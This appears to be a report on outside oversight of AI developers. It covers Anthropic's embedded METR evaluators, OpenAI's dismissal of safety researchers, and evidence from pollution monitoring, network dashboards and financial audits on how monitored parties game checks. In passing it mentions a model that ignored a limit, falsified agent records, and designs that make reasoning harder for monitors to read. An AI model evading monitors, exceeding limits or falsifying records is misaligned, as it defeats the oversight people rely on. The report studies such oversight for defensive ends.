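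The companies were less generous in the negotiations that followed. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, in The Indian Express, carries a Reuters account, based on unnamed sources, that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over evaluators' publications. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed. Anthropic replied that the description did not apply to all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications. It kept the right to approve reports by evaluators it had not worked with. OpenAI denied seeking approval over full texts, and said that it normally redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose major redactions.

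Anthropic announced an arrangement on 15 October that carries out most of Amodei's promise. Six METR employees have offices, company hardware and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing the redacted contents. The METR employees have no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models.

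The last exclusion could matter because a new design may make a model's reasoning harder for monitors to read, an effect Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to measure. METR could still compare catch rates before and after a change, but if they fell, it might not be able to explain why.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of evaluators, and METR is the only one on the highest. Evaluators on the middle tier will receive less access but may publish without approval. Those on the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, on the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, was the first embedded evaluator that Anthropic named, but the details of its access were still unsettled in October.

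The right to publish findings does not guarantee that outsiders can check them. METR could publish its conclusion about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, but because of Anthropic's redactions, readers have to take it largely on trust.

There is less evidence that OpenAI has kept Altman's promise. The review that METR and Redwood published in October doesn't count, because the work ended in August, before Altman made the promise. OpenAI described that work as a way to shape future collaborations, and there is no mention in the October coverage of a continuing arrangement like Anthropic's.

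### Resident inspectors in other industries

Anthropic compares its METR arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent examiners in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Charnock and colleagues add nuclear power and meat production as comparisons.

| Setting | Who is on site | Why the company admits them |
|---|---|---|
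| US nuclear plants | At least two resident inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission at each plant | Federal regulation |
| US banks with assets above $500 billion | A continuous team from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency | Federal law |
| US slaughterhouses | A federal inspector, present throughout slaughter | Federal law |
| Anthropic | Six METR employees | Its own agreement with METR |

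The main difference is legal. A slaughterhouse may not go on slaughtering animals for human food if its inspector leaves, whereas training at Anthropic would continue if METR's six employees left. Bank and nuclear supervisors also choose and employ their own inspectors, but Anthropic decides whom to invite.

On-site checking of AI developers most resembles bank supervision. Bank examiners and AI evaluators both have to choose a small part of a large volume of records and ask good questions about it, whereas a meat inspector can watch the process that creates the risk. Bank inspections also show that inspectors can have deep access to a firm and still keep its information secret. The European Central Bank's inspectors work in lockable rooms with read-only access to the relevant systems, and some senior US examiners are barred for a year afterwards from taking paid work from a bank they supervised.

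In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that the banking comparison counts against Anthropic. Krell says six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory, and that large banks get teams of rotating examiners with decades of established practice. Krell is right that METR will have to leave much unread, but six people working for a quarter provide 78 person-weeks, 26 times the effort of the first Anthropic review, which found several vulnerabilities.

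### Objections and replies

Evaluators who work in a company's office for years may come to share its assumptions. They may also soften a finding because they like the engineer responsible or hope for a job there. Rotating evaluators and making them wait before joining a company they reviewed would reduce both risks, but rotation loses the knowledge they have built up of the company's systems. Charnock et al. suggest that the evaluators' colleagues who are not embedded should also review the findings from time to time, which loses less of that knowledge.

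METR's record so far gives some reassurance. In May, METR (2026) published its original review of part of Anthropic's February risk report, along with an updated review that anticipated changes to the report and an appendix on the differences. It said it would publish another if Anthropic's final changes materially affected its opinions. That is good practice, but METR wrote this review months before its staff moved in.

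The companies worry more about trade secrets. The Indian Express reported that ideas under discussion in October included having employees observe the evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. Charnock and colleagues reply that an evaluator bound by such rules may be less of a risk than an employee, who may be able to go straight to a competitor. The harder problem is that the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. For example, the training method that makes a model persistent is valuable to rivals, but it may also explain why the model ignored a limit. A redaction rule cannot settle such cases unless someone other than the developer makes the final decision.

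Written findings can also end up in court. A federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and an AI developer could likewise be ordered to hand over a candid assessment of its monitoring. Developers that invite reviewers would then run a legal risk that others avoid, which might lead companies to decline reviews or restrict access. Contracts can require evaluators to warn the developer of a legal demand and to ask the court to keep sensitive parts confidential, but they cannot remove the risk, and Charnock and colleagues accept that developers will have to bear much of it. A law requiring every large developer to host reviewers would at least end the advantage of refusing.

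Qualified evaluators are scarce, and the rules that protect their independence make the shortage worse. If each of the six companies in the White House Accord hosted six evaluators, and each evaluator spent a year at one company and then a year away from all of them, the companies would need 72 evaluators to keep 36 in place. Evaluators also have more to read than they can manage alone. Semafor compared the transcripts from the Hugging Face investigation to about 10,000 typical novels, which three people reading a novel a day each would finish in about nine years. Evaluators therefore have to rely on AI to read for them, even though it made mistakes in that investigation.

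Developers choose their reviewers and may pay them. Even when a fee does not depend on the findings, those findings can affect whether the developer hires the same firm again the next year. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August, so it can probably manage without review fees, but even a independently funded evaluator needs permission to enter. Developers can also influence reports in subtle ways. РБК-Україна's *Контроль замість безпеки*, a Ukrainian summary of the Reuters reporting, states that OpenAI's changes to the Hugging Face report affected its structure, tone and emphasis, though the investigators maintained that their main conclusions were unchanged. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter calling for independent reviews, broad access and protection for evaluators against retaliation.

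Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms, so that developers cannot shop around for a lenient auditor, and a body that oversees auditors and can revoke their accreditation. The United States has such a body for financial auditors. A body that also assigned the auditors would probably do more than either reform, because developers could no longer choose their own.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

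Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both sides' accounts.

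The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can talk to an evaluator for good reasons and still break a rule about what to share or how to share it. OpenAI has not published evidence showing which rule the researchers broke, so outsiders cannot judge whether the company applied it fairly. Either way, other employees may become more cautious with evaluators because they cannot tell what the rules allow.

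Five days after the announcement, METR proposed that developers allow evaluators to interview staff in private, publish assessments promptly and disclose limits on access. Private interviews would help only if staff knew in advance what they could discuss. Anthropic has encouraged its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. A written rule like that at OpenAI might have prevented the dispute, or at least made it easier to settle.

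## What continuous reporting achieved in pollution control, cybersecurity and finance

The on-site reviews at Anthropic and OpenAI are too few and too recent to show whether frequent checks make anyone safer, but other fields have longer records. The best evidence comes from pollution control, where economists have compared official figures with independent measurements. How far that evidence applies to AI depends on whether outsiders can directly measure what is being reported, whether the measure means the same thing over time, and whether somebody has the power to act on a bad figure.

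| Setting | What the checkers measure | Who can act on a bad figure | Nearest counterpart in AI development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air monitors in US counties | Fine particles in the air | Federal regulator | Tests on dates the developer knows |
| Air monitors in Chinese cities | The same | Central government, which judges city leaders | Automatic reports from the developer's own monitors |
| Factories in Gujarat, India | Pollutants in smoke and waste water | State regulator, which can close a plant | Audits that the developer commissions |
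| US government networks | Devices, software and settings | Each agency, with central oversight | Coverage of agents at work |
| Company accounts | Money | Investors, regulators and courts | Yearly compliance audits |

### Cleaner air on monitoring days

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits particulate matter, the fine dust and soot in the air. A county that exceeds the limits faces stricter rules for its factories and can eventually lose federal approval for road projects. Many official monitors ran only one day in six, because staff had to collect the filters and send them to a laboratory. By a 1993 estimate, a site cost about $21,000 a year on that schedule and $41,000 if it ran every day. The EPA published the monitoring dates before each year began.

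*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data to compare air pollution on monitored and unmonitored days at sites where monitors ran every sixth day. The satellite passes over each morning and measures how much particles in the air dim the sunlight. In the areas around 1,193 sites between 2001 and 2013, its readings were 1.6% higher on unmonitored days. Pollution was about the same on all five unmonitored days and dropped abruptly on the sixth.

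Weather has no six-day cycle, so coincidence is unlikely. Zou also found no gap around monitors that ran every day or around monitors for pollutants with no legal limit. After a monitor closed permanently, the gap around it disappeared.

The gap was more than 7% in counties whose readings had been above the annual limit in the previous month, and there was almost no gap where the air had recently been clean. With a 7% gap on five days out of six, the true average is nearly 6% higher than the monitored average, so a county that appears to meet the limit could actually exceed it. The 6% figure is rough because the satellite measures the whole column of air at one moment, while the monitors sample air near the ground for 24 hours.

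Local governments probably played a part, since they knew the recent readings and most factories did not. On monitored days, cities were 10% more likely to start public warnings that ask people to drive less and save energy. Large gaps were more common in counties with many wood-product plants, which run at about 60% of capacity and can shift work to another day. Coal power plants often run around the clock and cannot easily do this.

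More frequent monitoring reduced the gaming. At sites that monitored one day in three, the gap was below 0.3% and could have been due to chance, although Zou still found some gaming at those with no daily monitor nearby. If costs rise in proportion to the number of samples, moving from one day in six to one in three would add about $4,000 a year per site, a fifth of what switching to daily monitoring would add.

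AI developers are more like the wood-product plant than the power station, because they can easily restore an approval step for the week of an inspection. However, Zou could detect the gaming only because a satellite was recording independently every day. Satellites can't record what AI agents do, so an outsider would need a log kept outside the developer's control, like the second log that caught falsified agent records.

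### Automatic monitors in China

China's central government has judged city leaders partly on environmental targets since 2005, which gave them a reason to report low pollution. It later automated air pollution monitoring, city by city. Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, compared reported pollution just before and just after each switch, in 654 separate comparisons. Actual pollution levels would not normally jump on the day a city changes its equipment, so a sudden jump in the reported figures suggests that the earlier ones were wrong.

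Reported levels of PM10, particles up to a hundredth of a millimetre across, rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher. If the automatic readings were accurate, the old reports had shown only about three quarters of the real pollution. Greenstone and colleagues found that poorer and more polluted cities had underreported more. People also searched online more for face masks and air filters after the switch, so the false figures had probably led some to go without protection.

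Officials could still distort the new equipment's readings. In some cities they sprayed water near the sensors, and in Xi'an they stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers. In 2016 the central government therefore took control of the stations from the cities. It divided them among six private firms, assigned each firm cities in several provinces, and paid the firms itself.

Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, found that cities responded to the reform by hiring their monitoring firm for other work. The chance that a city had given its monitoring firm such a contract was 12.5% before the reform and rose by 16.6 percentage points afterwards. The increase came from cities whose leaders were still young enough for promotion. After a city signed a contract, its reported pollution fell but the satellite readings did not. Cities also took less action against polluting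 companies near the stations. By a rough calculation, these contracts undid 65% to 130% of the reform's improvement in the cities that signed them.

The estimate has weaknesses, since satellite readings are less precise than those from ground monitors and cities chose when to sign contracts. Fisman and colleagues think the second weakness makes the effect look smaller than it was, because a firm hoping for a contract might have become lenient before it got one.

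The Chinese reform resembles the idea of a public body that assigns auditors to AI developers. It suggests that such a body would also have to ban auditors from selling other services to the developers they check. China's government did not impose that rule, and Fisman and colleagues speculate that such a ban might have discouraged firms from bidding. This problem would be worse in AI, where qualified evaluators are already scarce.

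AI developers could copy the automation more easily. Their software could send counts of flags and halts straight to a regulator, leaving staff no chance to edit them. But a developer chooses what its monitor looks for, whereas a factory does not choose what its sensor counts as a particle. Automation would therefore prevent false reporting of the monitor's results but would not improve the monitor itself.

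### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year and reports to the state's pollution regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that changed the rules for a random half of 473 plants. The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, more accurate auditors earned more.

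Under the old rules, the auditors' reports were badly wrong. For particulate matter, they compared with the independent readings as follows:

| Readings at plants under the old rules | Auditors' reports | Independent checks |
|---|---|---|
| Above the legal limit | 7% | 59% |
| Just below it (75% to 100% of the limit) | 73% | 19% |

Some auditors probably did not take the readings at all. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost an estimated 40,000.

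Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Some audit firms worked for plants in both groups, and they reported more truthfully under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The plants then cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which the regulator punished most harshly.

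The experiment introduced central payment, random assignment and repeat checks together, so it can't show which had the most effect. Duflo and colleagues argue that each would be weak alone. An auditor with a fixed fee could still take a bribe if nobody repeated the readings, and an auditor facing repeat checks would still profit from a reputation for leniency if plants could choose whom to hire. Some false reporting also continued. Auditors under the new system placed 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the independent checks.

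Alongside this trial, the same regulator doubled its own inspections at a random set of plants and randomized the timing of the extra visits. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, found that compliance rose only slightly. The regulator normally concentrates on plants it suspects, so half the plants get less than one visit a year while the dirtiest may get ten. In the paper's simulations, a visit that the regulator targeted itself cut pollution three times as much as a random one.

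In Gujarat, better incentives for auditors achieved more than extra visits, whereas in the United States more frequent monitoring nearly eliminated the gaming. The results differed because the American monitors gave accurate readings but on unrepresentative days, a problem that monitoring on more days fixed. The Gujarati auditors reported false readings, so more reports from them would mostly have added more false figures.

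Illinois will have AI developers hire and pay their own auditors, as Gujarat's plants did, and its rules on independence may not be enough. Gujarat's old system also had safeguards on paper. Auditors had to be recertified every two years, could not audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and risked losing their licence for a false report.

Repeat checks would work well for some AI evidence, because a second evaluator can test exactly the same saved checkpoint, whereas engineers who return to a chimney ten days later measure different smoke. Repeat checks would work badly for human conduct, because nobody can go back and measure again how carefully reviewers read their alerts in October.

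### Live meters without penalties

The closest test of near-real-time reporting took place in Surat, a textile-manufacturing city in Gujarat. The regulator required plants to install chimney meters that continuously measure particulate emissions and send the readings to a server. Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2020), in *Continuous Emissions Monitoring Systems (CEMS) in India*, compared 141 plants chosen at random to connect early with 139 that would connect later. Almost all the early plants still in operation connected, and none of the later ones sent data during the trial.

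Each week the regulator listed the five plants with the worst readings above the limit. A listed plant received a text message and an email. After a second week in a row it got a letter, after a third a meeting, and after a fourth a visit from an inspector who sampled its smoke.

The researchers found no difference in pollution between the two groups. One likely reason is that the regulator could not use meter readings to penalise a plant, because only samples taken in person were valid legal evidence. Another is that 40% of the comparison plants had also installed meters, and may have changed their behaviour even though nobody else could see the readings. The researchers designed the trial to detect a fall of about 20%, so it could also have missed a smaller effect.

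Each meter also has to be calibrated against a sample taken by hand. When the plants arranged this themselves, the readings were too low, and the regulator found much higher emissions after having the meters recalibrated independently. Continuous reporting can therefore be consistently wrong if the company being monitored also arranges the calibration.

In the next experiment, the regulator used the readings to run a market for pollution permits. *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2025) describes how the regulator put 162 of 318 plants, chosen at random, into the market. Each permit allowed a plant to emit one kilogram of particulates within a period of four to six weeks, and plants could buy and sell permits. A plant that emitted more than its permits allowed paid a fine of twice the maximum permit price for each extra kilogram. The regulator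 took the fine from a deposit the plant had already paid.

Plants in the market emitted 20% to 30% less pollution than plants that also had to install meters but stayed under the old rules. Plants in the market held enough permits to cover their emissions 99% of the time. Before the experiment, only 66% had met the old limit on smoke concentration, though that was a different test. The regulator fined a couple of plants in the first period, which Greenstone and colleagues credit with showing that the rules would be enforced.

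This trial cannot separate the effect of the fines from the effects of trading and the overall cap. The regulator also cut the cap during the experiment, from 280 to 170 tonnes a month, after the meters showed that the first cap was too high. It had based that cap on guesses about how hard the plants were running, and continuous data helped it correct the limit. AI developers are setting limits based on similarly thin evidence, and would need a way to revise them as data comes in.

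When a plant's meter stopped reporting, the regulator filled the gap with an assumed emissions figure that rose as more data went missing, so a plant that disconnected its meter had to buy more permits. Data has also gone missing from American air monitors. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 of them and found clusters of monitors in 14 metropolitan areas with gaps that looked strategic.

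A regulator could treat unmonitored AI agents the same way. Suppose reviewers confirm 2 harmful sessions in every 100,000 monitored sessions. If the regulator assumed a rate of 4 in every 100,000 for unmonitored sessions, a developer would improve its figures by extending coverage and would gain nothing by switching a monitor off.

A legislature could give AI regulators the legal power that was missing from the first Surat trial by making missed deadlines and incomplete logs punishable. But harmful sessions are harder to count consistently than kilograms of dust, because the count depends on the monitor, its threshold and the definition of a session. A fixed fine per confirmed case would reward developers for finding fewer cases. Automatic penalties are better suited to failures that don't depend on a developer's definitions, such as late reports or chips whose use the developer can't explain.

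### The US government's dashboards

Since 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security has run Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation (CDM), a programme that helps federal agencies monitor their computer networks. Software on each network lists the devices and programs it finds and compares their settings with a standard. The results go to the agency's dashboard, which feeds a central one. The programme will cost about $10 billion by 2031.

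*DHS and Selected Agencies Need to Address Shortcomings* (2020), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined three agencies that were among the furthest along in buying monitoring tools. None had met all the key requirements. Their dashboards showed the wrong number of devices, partly because the contractors who installed the tools had not always given each device a unique identifier. The agencies also did not consistently compare their settings with the federal standard. Three agencies cannot represent the whole government, but these three should have been ahead of the rest.

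Five years later, GAO's *Network Monitoring Program Needs Further Guidance and Actions* (2025) covered 23 agencies and was more favourable. It concluded that the programme had met two of its four goals, reducing known weaknesses and improving the response to incidents, and had partly met the others. Officials at 22 agencies said the programme had helped reduce their exposure to attack. But 21 agencies had not finished installing the tools for network security and data protection. Officials at seven agencies said poor data hampered automated reporting, so staff had to correct errors by hand, while officials at four said the programme had helped automate their reports.

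Most of this evidence is the opinion of the officials who run the system. It includes no comparison of break-ins at agencies with and without the tools, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The evidence of difficulties is stronger, because officials have little reason to invent them.

Errors in the device count distort every percentage based on it. The government expects agencies to report at least 90% of their equipment through the programme, but an agency that has overlooked a thousand laptops will overstate its share. AI developers face the same problem when they report what share of their agents' work their monitors read. A register that gives each job an identifier before work begins, like OpenAI's Control Room, is a better starting point for the count than a search for devices already in use.

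AI developers lack a detailed standard to compare against. Software can check whether a laptop's settings match the federal benchmark, but there is no equivalent list of the permissions a coding agent should have.

The government is also trying to automate the checks on its suppliers. In March 2025, FedRAMP, which approves cloud services for federal use, announced a redesign called FedRAMP 20x to replace much of its written documentation with automated checks. This approach is promising for cloud companies because they already manage their machines through software and because agencies can refuse to buy a service that fails. Large AI developers also manage their machines through software, but they would face the same pressure to pass only if their customers made it a condition of purchase.

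### Why financial audits are still yearly

Finance is better suited to continuous assurance than pollution control or cybersecurity. Money has a fixed unit, accounting rules define how to record it, and an auditor can compare a company's books with its bank's. Regulators and courts can punish false accounts. Yet more than three decades after AT&T's experiment, outside auditors still give investors their main opinion once a year. Continuous auditing has developed mostly as a tool for companies' internal auditors.

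Weak demand is probably a bigger obstacle to continuous auditing than technology, since AT&T's software could already check billing data as it came in. The law requires a yearly opinion, and an outside auditor who signed one every week would take on more liability for a product that few clients have to buy. The hardest parts of an audit also require judgement, such as whether customers will pay their debts or how much a lawsuit will cost, and software cannot settle these questions by reading every invoice.

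Finance has also struggled with auditors' incentives, the problem that Gujarat's experiment addressed. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, three former heads of the US securities regulator supported requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but the 2002 reform law did not require it. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of outside auditors.

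They also cite two studies of credit rating agencies. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared an agency paid by the companies it rates with one paid by investors. The two disagreed more about companies that were likely to bring the first agency more business. Griffin and Tang (2011) found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged complex investments more accurately than the team that dealt with clients. The gap between the two teams' judgements predicted which ratings the agency would later lower.

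AI developers might copy that division by keeping the staff who check a model after release separate from those who approved it. An annual audit opinion is more useful for accounts than for models, because an investor can still learn much about a company's debts and property from last year's accounts.
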